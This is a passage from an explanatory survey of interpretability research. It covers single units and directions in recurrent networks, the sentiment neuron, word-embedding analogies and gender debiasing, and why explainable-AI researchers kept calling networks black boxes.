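Number agreement might be unusual in depending on so few units. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) compared many linguistic properties in LSTM-based translation systems and language models. They recorded the activations for each word of a text and trained a linear classifier to predict a label, such as "noun" or "month", from them. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their classifier weights and counted how many of the top neurons made up a quarter of the total weight for each label.

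Months of the year needed only a couple of neurons. The ten words that most activated one of these neurons were nine months and "presidential". Other small, fixed categories, such as the marker for the end of a sentence, needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which have many more members, needed several dozen each. Some properties therefore seem to be concentrated in fewer neurons than others, and describing the network's knowledge as distributed is too general.

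Dalvi and colleagues also tested how much information the low-ranked neurons contained. In a translation system, a classifier that used every neuron to predict English parts of speech was 93.5% accurate. New classifiers reached 89.1% with only the top-ranked tenth of the neurons and 80.6% with only the bottom-ranked tenth, so the information was spread over the whole layer, but unevenly.

For comparison with these scores, giving each word its most common part of speech was right 91.6% of the time. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising individual words, even if the network did not represent "noun" as a category. The rankings also show which neurons are useful to the classifier, and these may not be the ones the translation system relies on most. The researchers found that a different ranking was better at identifying the neurons that mattered for translation. They trained several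 networks on the same task and ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of some neuron in another network. Removing the 50 best-matched neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered a standard translation score by 15 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, while removing the 50 worst-matched lowered it by half a point. Some of the best-matched neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence.

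### Single cells or the whole state

All of this work looks for meaning in individual units, or in a ranking of them. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, argued that inspecting cells one at a time misses any function that several cells share, and misreads any cell that has several functions. Their example was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with only 15 units. It learned to solve arithmetic problems such as "ten minus (five plus three)", reading them one symbol at a time.

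Even in a network this small, coloured plots of the cells were inconclusive. Two cells changed sharply whenever the correct procedure switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no influence on the answer. Hupkes and colleagues therefore started from hypotheses about the network's procedure. For example, when the network has just read the 3 in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), it should be storing 2 − 3 = −1 if it solves each bracket separately, or 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 if it keeps a running total.

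They worked out the number each procedure would store at every step and trained a linear model, called a diagnostic classifier, to read it from all 15 units together. On problems with nine numbers, the classifier's predictions correlated with the correct values at 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the separate brackets. The network evidently kept something close to a running total, although the fit was poor for problems whose brackets are nested on the right. A diagnostic classifier shows that the network's state contains information, but not that the network uses it, so it is weaker evidence of use than the ablation of the number units.

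Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, went further and explained how a network's whole state changes as it processes text. They trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The activity of individual units seemed uninterpretable, and they cited the ablation results of Morcos and colleagues as a reason to think that a few interpretable units could be misleading.

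In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state, far fewer than before training. A search also found about 500 fixed points, which are states that stay almost the same when the network receives no further input. These points lay roughly along a single line. Physicists and neuroscientists call this arrangement a line attractor, and a network can use it to store a quantity as a position on the line. Words such as "delicious" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

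If s is the position along the line and p(w) is the push from word w, the network approximately computes

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + p(wₜ).

This has the same form as the update of a single LSTM cell, with λ in place of the forget gate. The slowest-fading direction kept information for about 1,000 words, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.999. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a word at the beginning would still have about 84% of its effect at the end. In the next-slowest directions, which kept information for about 100 words, only 17% would remain.

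The researchers found nearly the same mechanism in four kinds of recurrent network and on three collections of reviews. In most cases, the networks mainly added up favourable and unfavourable words. This is consistent with their accuracy, which left little for a subtler mechanism to explain. An ordinary classifier that ignores word order was right on 93.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and on a collection of film reviews it did better than all four recurrent networks.

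Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this account. It does not cover phrases such as "not bad", and handling them may be what gave the LSTM its advantage on Yelp. The linear approximation predicted each next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a review, and replacing the network with the approximation made the classifications much worse.

Their result supports the premise that knowledge is diffuse but contradicts the premise that people can't read it. The running total had no dedicated cell, yet a person can state what it is, how each word changes it and how long it lasts. Single cells can still be the right level of description. Only two cells carried number across a sentence in the English network, and describing the state as a whole would have made the separate roles of the input and forget gates harder to see.

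The design of an LSTM may partly explain the difference. Each gate acts on one cell, so information that the network must erase at a particular moment is easiest to manage in its own cell. Suppose a network stores two facts, each as a 1, but mixes them, so that one cell holds their sum, 2, and another their difference, 0. To erase the second fact and keep the first, both cells must become 1. A forget gate can reduce 2 to 1 but cannot turn 0 into 1, so the input gate would have to write a value that depends on the first fact. A network tracking grammatical number has to erase selectively like this at every new subject. The sentiment of one review only has to accumulate, so a network can store it along any direction. It can also use a single unit, as a network trained to predict the text of reviews largely did.

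## The sentiment neuron: one unit that classifies reviews

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network only to predict the next byte of text, usually a letter, space or punctuation mark in English. The network stored the tone of a review largely in one unit, although its training included no sentiment labels. The training data consisted of 82 million Amazon product reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In this LSTM variant, each input character has its own effect on how the old state carries over. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

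The researchers tested whether such low-level training could produce a useful summary of a text's meaning. They ran the trained network on labelled passages, recorded all 4,096 cell values after the last byte of each, and trained a simple classifier on those values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was 91.8% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that system, which had used 6,920.

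### How a penalty exposed one unit

The classifier gives each unit i a weight wᵢ, adds up the weighted cell values and calls the review favourable if the total is high enough. Its training program chose the weights that minimised

error + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This term is an L1 penalty. It charges for each weight in proportion to its size, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty charges for the square of each weight instead.

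An L1 penalty tends to put weight on the unit that carries a signal most strongly and ignore weaker copies, while an L2 penalty spreads weight across them. Suppose units A and B carry exactly the same information, but A swings between −1 and 1 while B swings only between −0.5 and 0.5. The classifier needs a score of 2 for a favourable review. The L1 penalty is smallest, at 2, with a weight of 2 on A and none on B. Using B alone would take a weight of 4. The L2 penalty is smallest, at 3.2, with weights of 1.6 on A and 0.8 on B, compared with 4 for using A alone.

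Radford and colleagues noticed that the L1 penalty worked better than L2 when labels were scarce, and that the resulting classifier used surprisingly few units. One unit stood out when they looked at the weights. After the network read film reviews from IMDB, this unit's values fell into two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The difference is about 145 reviews in a test set of 25,000.

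Luck in choosing the unit cannot explain this result, because the best of 4,096 units guessing at random would have scored only about 51% on a test set of that size. Radford and colleagues also concluded that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the network retained, but this doesn't follow. In the invented example, adding B to a classifier that already uses A would not improve it, although B contains all the information that A contains.

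### The unit while the network reads and writes

The unit's value changes character by character. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" change it sharply, and OpenAI noted that it also shifts at the ends of phrases. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which may differ from the sentiment of the whole review.

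A classifier that uses the final cell values can be misled by the last words of a review. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. The accuracy of a classifier using all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.2%. One extra word had little effect on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but ten extra words lowered accuracy to 50–53%. Averaging each cell's value over the whole text, instead of using the last one, largely prevented these drops.

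The network can also write reviews by repeatedly choosing the next byte from its own predictions. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 throughout, the samples they published were mostly enthusiastic, and when they held it at −1, the samples were mostly complaints. Some of the complaints still contained praise, including one that began with "Great little item". The researchers suggested that this might be due to the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

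Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, measured this kind of steering with a rebuilt network. They generated 20 new reviews from each of 1,000 real Amazon reviews and 1,000 real Yelp reviews, then used a separate classifier to check whether the tone matched the original. Holding the sentiment unit at a fixed value raised the share of matches from 63.2% to 70.7% for Amazon reviews but made no clear difference for Yelp reviews (71.0% before, 70.1% after). The classifier was about 96% accurate on real reviews, so a unit with full control over tone should have produced far more matches, and the unit looks less powerful in these measurements than in the published samples.

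### Enough to read, needed by the network, or the only store

A unit in a network can be sufficient for reading a concept, necessary for the network's own work, or the only place where the network stores the concept. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others. For example, a speedometer is enough to tell a driver the car's speed, but the car would go just as fast without it, and the turning of the wheels contains the same information.

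Donnelly and Roegiest trained classifiers on Radford and colleagues' network with all its units, with every unit except the sentiment unit, and with the sentiment unit alone:

| Test material | All units | All except the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short film reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews of products | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
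| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

The last column shows that the unit alone classifies sentiment fairly accurately, though less so in short texts. It does almost as well as the whole layer on IMDB, but makes about 40% more errors than the layer on SST. The original comparison used IMDB and so did not show this larger gap.

Other units also carry information about sentiment. Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and the other 4,095 units together did better than it did on all four collections. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most beat the sentiment unit, although only about one in 40 would include it. Some other single units also rivalled it, but many were poor predictors.

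Random groups can do this well even if each unit contains only a little information about sentiment. Suppose a review's sentiment is 1 or −1, and each of 100 units records it with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 5. One unit would give the right answer 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 reduces the noise to 0.5, and the average is right 98% of the time. Real units share much of their noise, so the gain is smaller, but a classifier can still combine many weak signals into a strong one. The comparison also gives the group a hundred adjustable weights and the sentiment unit only one, so it shows that other units contain information about sentiment but doesn't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary.

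These tests don't show whether the network needs the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but left it running inside the network. Units in an LSTM receive one another's previous outputs, so the other units could have got their sentiment information from the removed unit. To test for this, a researcher would have to hold the unit at zero while the network processes text, then measure how much worse the network predicts the next byte and how well a new classifier can detect sentiment from the remaining units. Lakretz and colleagues switched off their number units inside a running network, so they have stronger evidence that the network needed them.

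The steering experiments are the best evidence that the network uses the sentiment unit at all. If changing the unit's value changes the text, the unit must affect later computations. But a unit can affect the text without being necessary, and the weak effects that Adelani and colleagues measured could be explained by other units supplying the same information.

The result gives the black-box view mixed support. Sentiment is spread across much of the layer, as the premise of diffuseness predicts, but a person can read most of it from one unit's activation. Donnelly and Roegiest warned that relying on one understandable neuron may bias a classifier, and the drop of about three points on short texts supports their warning. Their suggestion that the unit sometimes makes classification worse is less convincing, because it rests on a difference of 0.11 points on SST.

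### Retrained networks

The sentiment neuron does not appear to be an accident of one training run. A 2018 revision of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network that differed from the first only in how its weights were expressed during training. Its best unit, chosen on separate validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDB, slightly more than the original unit.

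Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the network and again found one strongly predictive unit, but its sign was reversed, so high values meant a negative review. They noted that a reproduction by NVIDIA had the same reversal. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of a cell's value along with the weights into and out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

*Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) describes how NVIDIA cut the training time from a month to hours. The retrained networks, which were the same size, scored 90.2% to 91.5% on SST and 91.7% to 92.5% on IMDB. These scores come from all the units together, so they confirm that the layer as a whole contains sentiment but do not test the single unit. NVIDIA's released code, *sentiment discovery*, allows that test because by default it also fits a classifier to the one most relevant neuron.

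The finding is therefore repeatable, at least for one architecture trained on one collection of reviews. A similar network trained on music gave a different result. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (Ferreira and Whitehead, 2019) trained a multiplicative LSTM, also with 4,096 units, to predict the next symbol in piano arrangements of video game music. A classifier with an L1 penalty told positive from negative phrases with 89.8% accuracy, but it used 161 units, and no single unit dominated. To steer the music, Ferreira and Whitehead had to search for a combination of adjustments to all 161. Listeners agreed that the pieces meant to be positive were positive but found the negative ones ambiguous.

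### What training on reviews contributed

Radford and colleagues chose Amazon reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment. They suggested that the unit might have arisen because sentiment is so useful for predicting a review's text. As an invented example, suppose half of all reviews are favourable, and "great" follows "This product is" in 20% of favourable reviews and 2% of hostile ones. A network that doesn't represent tone should give "great" a probability of 11%, while one that has detected a favourable tone can give it 20%. Prediction error is usually measured as −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the text that actually follows. When "great" follows in a favourable review, using the tone reduces the error on that word from 3.18 to 2.32 bits. The same information also helps predict later words of praise or criticism.

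Tone would rarely help a network predict encyclopedia text as much as it helps with reviews, so training would put less pressure on the network to track it. Radford and colleagues made a similar point about earlier sentence models trained on novels, which they thought could not be expected to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, also chose Amazon reviews over a collection of books because reviews are rich in emotional context.

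The network's weaknesses fit this explanation. It was no better than other methods at separating subjective sentences from objective ones, and it did poorly at judging how close two image captions were in meaning. Radford and colleagues pointed out that a sentence such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" is unlike anything in a product review.

The method had limits even on other kinds of review. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using 10,000 times as many added little more than one percentage point. With all the training data, the classifier reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most common words and short phrases. Presumably, a few labels are enough to find a strong sentiment signal and set a threshold, but more labels cannot add knowledge that the network never learned. It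 was trained on Amazon reviews, which contain little about hospitality or a restaurant's location. The researchers also suspected that a network reading byte by byte focuses on the last few sentences of a long review.

Even useful information does not have to end up in a single unit. The recurrent networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained to classify reviews kept a running total of sentiment as a position along a line that combined many units. Radford and colleagues suggested that an LSTM's cell-by-cell gates may favour single units. This pressure could be stronger in a network that predicts text, because it has to update its estimate of the tone mid-review while keeping information about the product. But the music network had the same kind of gates, so gates alone are not enough. It also had far less training data, and sentiment may be less helpful for predicting notes than words,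 so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

OpenAI believed that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. It now seems more plausible that such networks generally learn sentiment than that they represent it in a single unit, since *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a sentiment direction in the activations of GPT-2 Small. The number of units a concept needs can also vary with the task. In *BARTSmiles* (2022), a model trained on unlabeled molecules, one neuron predicted a property of drug compounds with a score of 0.77, and seven neurons predicted it with a score of 0.987. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

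## Directions: word-embedding analogies

The review networks sometimes stored sentiment in one unit and sometimes along a direction that combined many. A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. People can rarely interpret a single coordinate of these vectors, but they can often interpret the direction given by the difference between two words' vectors. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

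### How word2vec places words

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two small models that became known as word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, is trained to predict the words up to ten places before and after a given word. Earlier language models had passed word vectors through a non-linear hidden layer. The word2vec models omit that layer, which made training fast enough for billions of words.

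Most later studies used a version of skip-gram from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. It gives every word two vectors: w, for when it is the word in the middle, and c, for when it is a neighbour. For each pair of words that occur close together in the text, training increases

log σ(w · c) + k E[log σ(−w · c′)].

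Here w · c is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, c′ is the vector of a randomly drawn word, and k is the number of random words per real pair. The first term pulls a word's vector towards the vectors of its actual neighbours, and the second pushes it away from those of random words. "King" and "queen" have many of the same neighbours, so their vectors become similar.

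This formula also explains why single coordinates mean so little. The vectors affect it only through dot products, and rotating them all with a matrix Q leaves every dot product unchanged, since (Qw) · (Qc) = w · c. Any rotated copy of a trained embedding is therefore as good as the original, so training has little tendency to align a concept with a single coordinate. An image network applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, so its axes can matter, as the rotation test on AlexNet showed.

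Rotation preserves the relations between words. In an invented example with two coordinates, man is (2, 1), woman is (3, 1), king is (1, 6) and queen is (4, 6). The first coordinate looks like femaleness and the second like royalty. Rotating everything by 45 degrees changes the offset woman − man from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and the offset queen − king from (3, 0) to (2.12, 2.12). Both coordinates now mix gender and royalty, but the two offsets are still parallel.

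### The analogy test

Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig had already found that vectors from a recurrent network could solve analogies. To answer "a is to a* as b is to what?", a program picks

x* = arg max cos(x, b − a + a*),

where cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u||v|) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program searches the whole vocabulary except for a, a* and b.

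Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 such questions in 14 types. Five types are about meaning, such as capital cities and male and female relatives, and nine are about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. They made the questions by listing word pairs and combining them. For example, 68 American cities paired with their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would score almost nothing. Their best skip-gram model, trained on 6 billion words of news text with 1,000 coordinates per word, answered 65.6% correctly.

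In the invented example, king − man + woman is (1, 6) − (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (2, 6). The cosines with this target are:

| Word | Cosine with (2, 6) |
|---|---|
| King | 0.988 |
| Queen | 0.965 |
| Man | 0.707 |
| Woman | 0.600 |

The word closest to "king" − "man" + "woman" is "king". The program returns "queen" only because the test excludes words in the question. The offset from "man" to "woman" is exactly parallel to the offset from "king" to "queen" but only a third as long, so adding it to "king" gives a point closer to "king" than to "queen".

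### Right answers without the offset

Real embeddings behave the same way. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested skip-gram vectors without the exclusion rule. The closest word to the target was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Much of the method's accuracy therefore depends on the exclusion rule, and it is unclear how much the offset adds.

To find out, Linzen kept the rule but left out parts of the sum. These are the overall scores for vectors trained with a window of five words on either side:

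| Method | Target for the "queen" question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full offset | king − man + woman | 60% |
| Without a | king + woman | 31% |
| Only b | king | 24% |

The full offset always did better than the other two methods, but for some relations it added little. Taking the nearest neighbour of a singular noun found the plural 70% of the time, and adding the offset in the wrong direction still found it 45% of the time. The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose we add the word "apple" at (5, 1) and compute king + man − woman, which moves the target away from "queen" to (0, 6). "Queen" is again the answer, because its cosine with the target is 0.832 and that of "apple" is only 0.196.

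Linzen also reversed the questions. If adding an offset to Chicago gives Illinois, subtracting it from Illinois should give Chicago. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and states. The drop for cities and states can be explained by the fact that many cities share a state, so their offsets cannot all be equal. The drop from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals is harder to explain, because each country has one capital.

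Some algebra shows what the test would require without the exclusion rule. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and let θ be the angle between the two offsets, a* − a and b* − b. The correct word, b*, scores higher than b only if

|a* − a| cos θ > ½ |b* − b|.

When the offsets are equally long, they therefore have to point within 60 degrees of each other. The offsets that the test compares are not similar enough in direction. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that short offsets were not the reason the program returns b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, had suggested that the offset is usually too small to move b to another word. But if every offset in a relation is small, b* is also close to b, so a small step is enough.

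Two offsets can fail this condition and still have much in common. Random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets would be five times the typical chance value, though far too low to pass. Real offsets probably have a shared part and a part specific to each pair. Averaging preserves the shared part and cancels much of the rest, which would explain why Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points when they averaged the offsets of ten example pairs.

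### Uneven results across relations

The original test also covered mostly easy relations. Rogers and colleagues used a harder test, with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. They ran it on vectors from GloVe, a method that fits word vectors directly to counts of how often words occur together. They also tried a method that learns from many examples instead of one pair. For the "queen" question, it trains a classifier to recognise female words, then looks for a word close to "king" that the classifier accepts.

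| Relations | Example | Offset | Offset, input words allowed | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 59.5% | 10.5% | 77.9% |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece | 26.3% | 10.8% | 45.1% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 10.2% | 2.1% | 25.2% |
| Word formation | mad : madness | 8.2% | 0.3% | 29.0% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% | 44.3% |

The offset method works mainly when the correct answer is already close to b, the word to which the offset is added. Accuracy was 85.5% when the cosine between b and the correct answer was between 0.8 and 0.9, and 1.3% when it was below 0.1. Even a relation that looks regular gave inconsistent offsets. Rogers and colleagues took the offsets from ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell" and applied each to "marry". Only the offset from "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry", while the others led to words such as "marries", "eloped"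 and "fiancée".

The exclusion rule can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. The answer to "Snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the program cannot return because the word appears in the question.

The classifier's scores show that a word's vector can contain information about a relation that one pair's offset does not recover, so a low score on the analogy test is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the relation. Allowing the input words as answers hardly changed the classifier's overall score (44.7%), so, unlike the offset method, the classifier does not depend on excluding them. However, it learned from many more examples than the offset method uses, and it was much less accurate for distant words.

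### Why relations become directions

Several researchers have tried to explain why the arithmetic works at all. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all vectors have length 1, the program picks the same word as if it were maximising

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

On this reading, "queen" is chosen because it is similar to "king" and "woman" and less similar to "man". The formula also explains some errors, since one large similarity can outweigh the other two. For the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", it gives "Mosul" instead of "Iraq" because Mosul is so similar to Baghdad. In one set of vectors, the similarities to England, London and Baghdad give Mosul a score of 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244 and Iraq a score of 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying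 the two wanted similarities and dividing by the unwanted one, which gives Iraq 0.259 and Mosul 0.236.

Levy and Goldberg built these vectors from word counts, without a neural network. Each coordinate measured how strongly a word is associated with one particular neighbour in one particular position. With the original formula, the count-based vectors answered 45.1% of the questions from Mikolov and colleagues' test, against 62.7% for skip-gram. With the multiplied formula, they answered 68.2% and skip-gram 66.7%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the neural model preserves patterns already present in the counts rather than discovering new ones. The count-based coordinates are also readable: "king" has 51,409 nonzero coordinates, and the three largest stand for parts of monarchs' names, including "Adulyadej".

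In a separate paper the same year, Levy and Goldberg connected the two kinds of vector. They proved that skip-gram with enough coordinates would reach

w · c = PMI(x, y) − log k, where PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often words x and y occur together than they would by chance. Here w is the vector of x and c the neighbour vector of y. Subtracting this equation for "king" from the same equation for "queen" gives

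(queen − king) · c = log [p(y | queen) / p(y | king)].

If "her" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", then the offsets queen − king and woman − man both have a dot product of log 8, or 2.08, with the neighbour vector for "her". If "throne" is equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally rare near "man" and "woman", both offsets have a dot product of 0 with its neighbour vector. When the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary, the two offsets must be identical. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved this conjecture from the GloVe paper for skip-gram embeddings that reproduce the PMI values exactly.

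A relation corresponds to a direction in the embedding space when swapping one member of a pair for the other changes the probabilities of surrounding words by the same factors in every pair. Gender meets this condition fairly well because it affects nearby pronouns, names and titles in similar ways. The match is never perfect, partly because words have other meanings. Rogers and colleagues point out, for example, that "Queen" is also the name of a band.

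Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that researchers can check from counts alone. An exact analogy requires PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) to be the same for every pair in the relation, along with some further conditions. Real relations never meet this requirement exactly, but analogies should work better the less the quantity varies. Across the 14 types of question, the correlation between its variance and accuracy was −0.70. The amount of data also matters. Well-known capitals and their countries occurred together a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, and accuracy on those questions was 95.4%. For currencies and their countries, the median was 19 times and accuracy was 9.2%.

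Real embeddings have only a few hundred coordinates and reproduce the PMI values with considerable error. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, note that this error seems larger than the gap between the right answer and the runner-up, so it could in principle make every analogy fail. In their model of text, a topic vector drifts slowly, and each word appears with a probability proportional to exp(topic · word). If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the model's PMI values are approximately proportional to the dot products of word vectors. Arora and colleagues argue that spreading a large vocabulary evenly over few dimensions also reduces the effect of the errors on analogies.

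They report that their word vectors are fairly evenly spread. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not, and their theorem requires other idealised conditions, such as word vectors and neighbour vectors that differ only in scale. These theories are consistent with Linzen's measurements. They explain why text should push offsets towards being parallel, but tests show that the offsets in real embeddings are often far from parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that inexact analogies still come out right partly because the input words are excluded as answers.

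### Finding and removing a gender direction

If gender corresponds to a direction, someone can measure how far any word lies along it, or try to delete it. Tolga Bolukbasi and others did both in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They searched for pairs of nearby words whose offset lined up with a gender offset, and asked people which of the resulting analogies were stereotypes. Their questionnaire gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype and "king : man :: queen : woman" as an appropriate analogy. To remove the bias from a word that should be neutral, they subtracted its component along the gender direction:

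w′ = w − (w · g)g,

where g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. Afterwards w′ · g = 0, so the word lies on neither the male nor the female side.

The analogies in this debate were weaker evidence of bias than they seemed. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that a program that may not repeat an input word cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", however unbiased the embedding is. They reran well-known examples on Google's published word2vec vectors with the rule switched off:

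| Question | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Without the rule, the program often repeats an input word even when that is the wrong answer, which is the main reason accuracy on Mikolov and colleagues' test fell from 74% to 21%. A biased embedding could therefore also produce "doctor", so the right-hand column does not show that the embedding is unbiased. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies to measure them.

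The search for parallel pairs avoids part of this problem because nobody has to choose the word "doctor" in advance, but its results depend on arbitrary settings. When Nissim and colleagues applied it to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the answer was "nurse" with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, "midwife" with the original 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. They also describe a team that accidentally reversed its questions about race and still reported offensive answers. In a later version of that team's paper, one of the reported words had an average rank of about 7,172 among the program's answers.

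In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined embeddings after the gender direction was deleted and concluded that this hides gender bias without removing it. Words with similar stereotypes still clustered together, so gender could be recovered from a word's neighbours. The gender direction, like the sentiment neuron, was not the only place where the model stored the information. As an invented example, let the first of two coordinates be the gender direction, with "nurse" at (1, 2), "receptionist" at (1, 3) and "engineer" at (−1, −2). Removing the gender direction leaves (0, 2), (0, 3) and (0, −2). The first coordinate is now the same for all three words, but the second still separates the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male one.

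### What a shallow model can show

Word2vec is a neural network only in a thin sense. Once trained, it is a table of vectors with no hidden layers. Mikolov and colleagues compared it with networks that do have a non-linear hidden layer, using the same 320 million words of training text and 640 coordinates per word:

| Model | Non-linear hidden layer | Questions about meaning | Questions about grammar |
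|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | yes | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | yes | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW (the other word2vec model) | no | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | no | 55% | 59% |

The simpler models did better, so the analogies do not depend on depth, and adding a hidden layer may make offsets less regular. The comparison covers only the networks' input word vectors, not what the hidden layers compute from them.

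The analogies are evidence against the black-box view because they show that people can interpret knowledge even when it is spread out. In word2vec, gender is spread over hundreds of coordinates, but a person can find it by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", without first finding a "gender coordinate". The result is approximate, and the method works much better for some relations than for others.

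Word-embedding analogies provide almost no evidence about how a deep network uses a direction that represents a concept, because word2vec has no later layers to use it. Ablating a unit can test what a network does with it, but editing a word vector only changes that word's similarity to other words, which follows from the definition of cosine similarity. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that large language models also represent concepts as directions, therefore needed evidence from inside those models.

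## Why explainable AI kept the black-box view

By 2018 researchers had described units in image networks that match lamps, memory cells that track quotations and a single unit that sorts reviews by tone. In the same years explainable AI, or XAI, became a field with its own surveys and a military research programme run by DARPA. XAI researchers still called deep networks black boxes, although their surveys cited several of these findings and DARPA paid a team to build on the work with labelled units.

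### What the field meant by a black box

XAI researchers agreed on the label "black box". Gunning described machine learning models as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand" in a 2017 progress report on DARPA's programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues surveyed about 400 contributions in a 2019 paper, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and wrote that people had always considered neural networks black boxes. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada put "Peeking Inside the Black-Box" in the title of their 2018 survey. Researchers who did look inside networks reported the same opinion. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that people typically view recurrent networks as black boxes, and Zhou and colleagues wrote that people often describe image networks this way.

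There was less agreement about what "black box" meant. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a system that hides its internal logic from the user. One of the survey's examples is COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend using a formula that its maker keeps secret. Under this definition, a secret formula is a black box however simple it is, and discoveries about neural networks don't change that.

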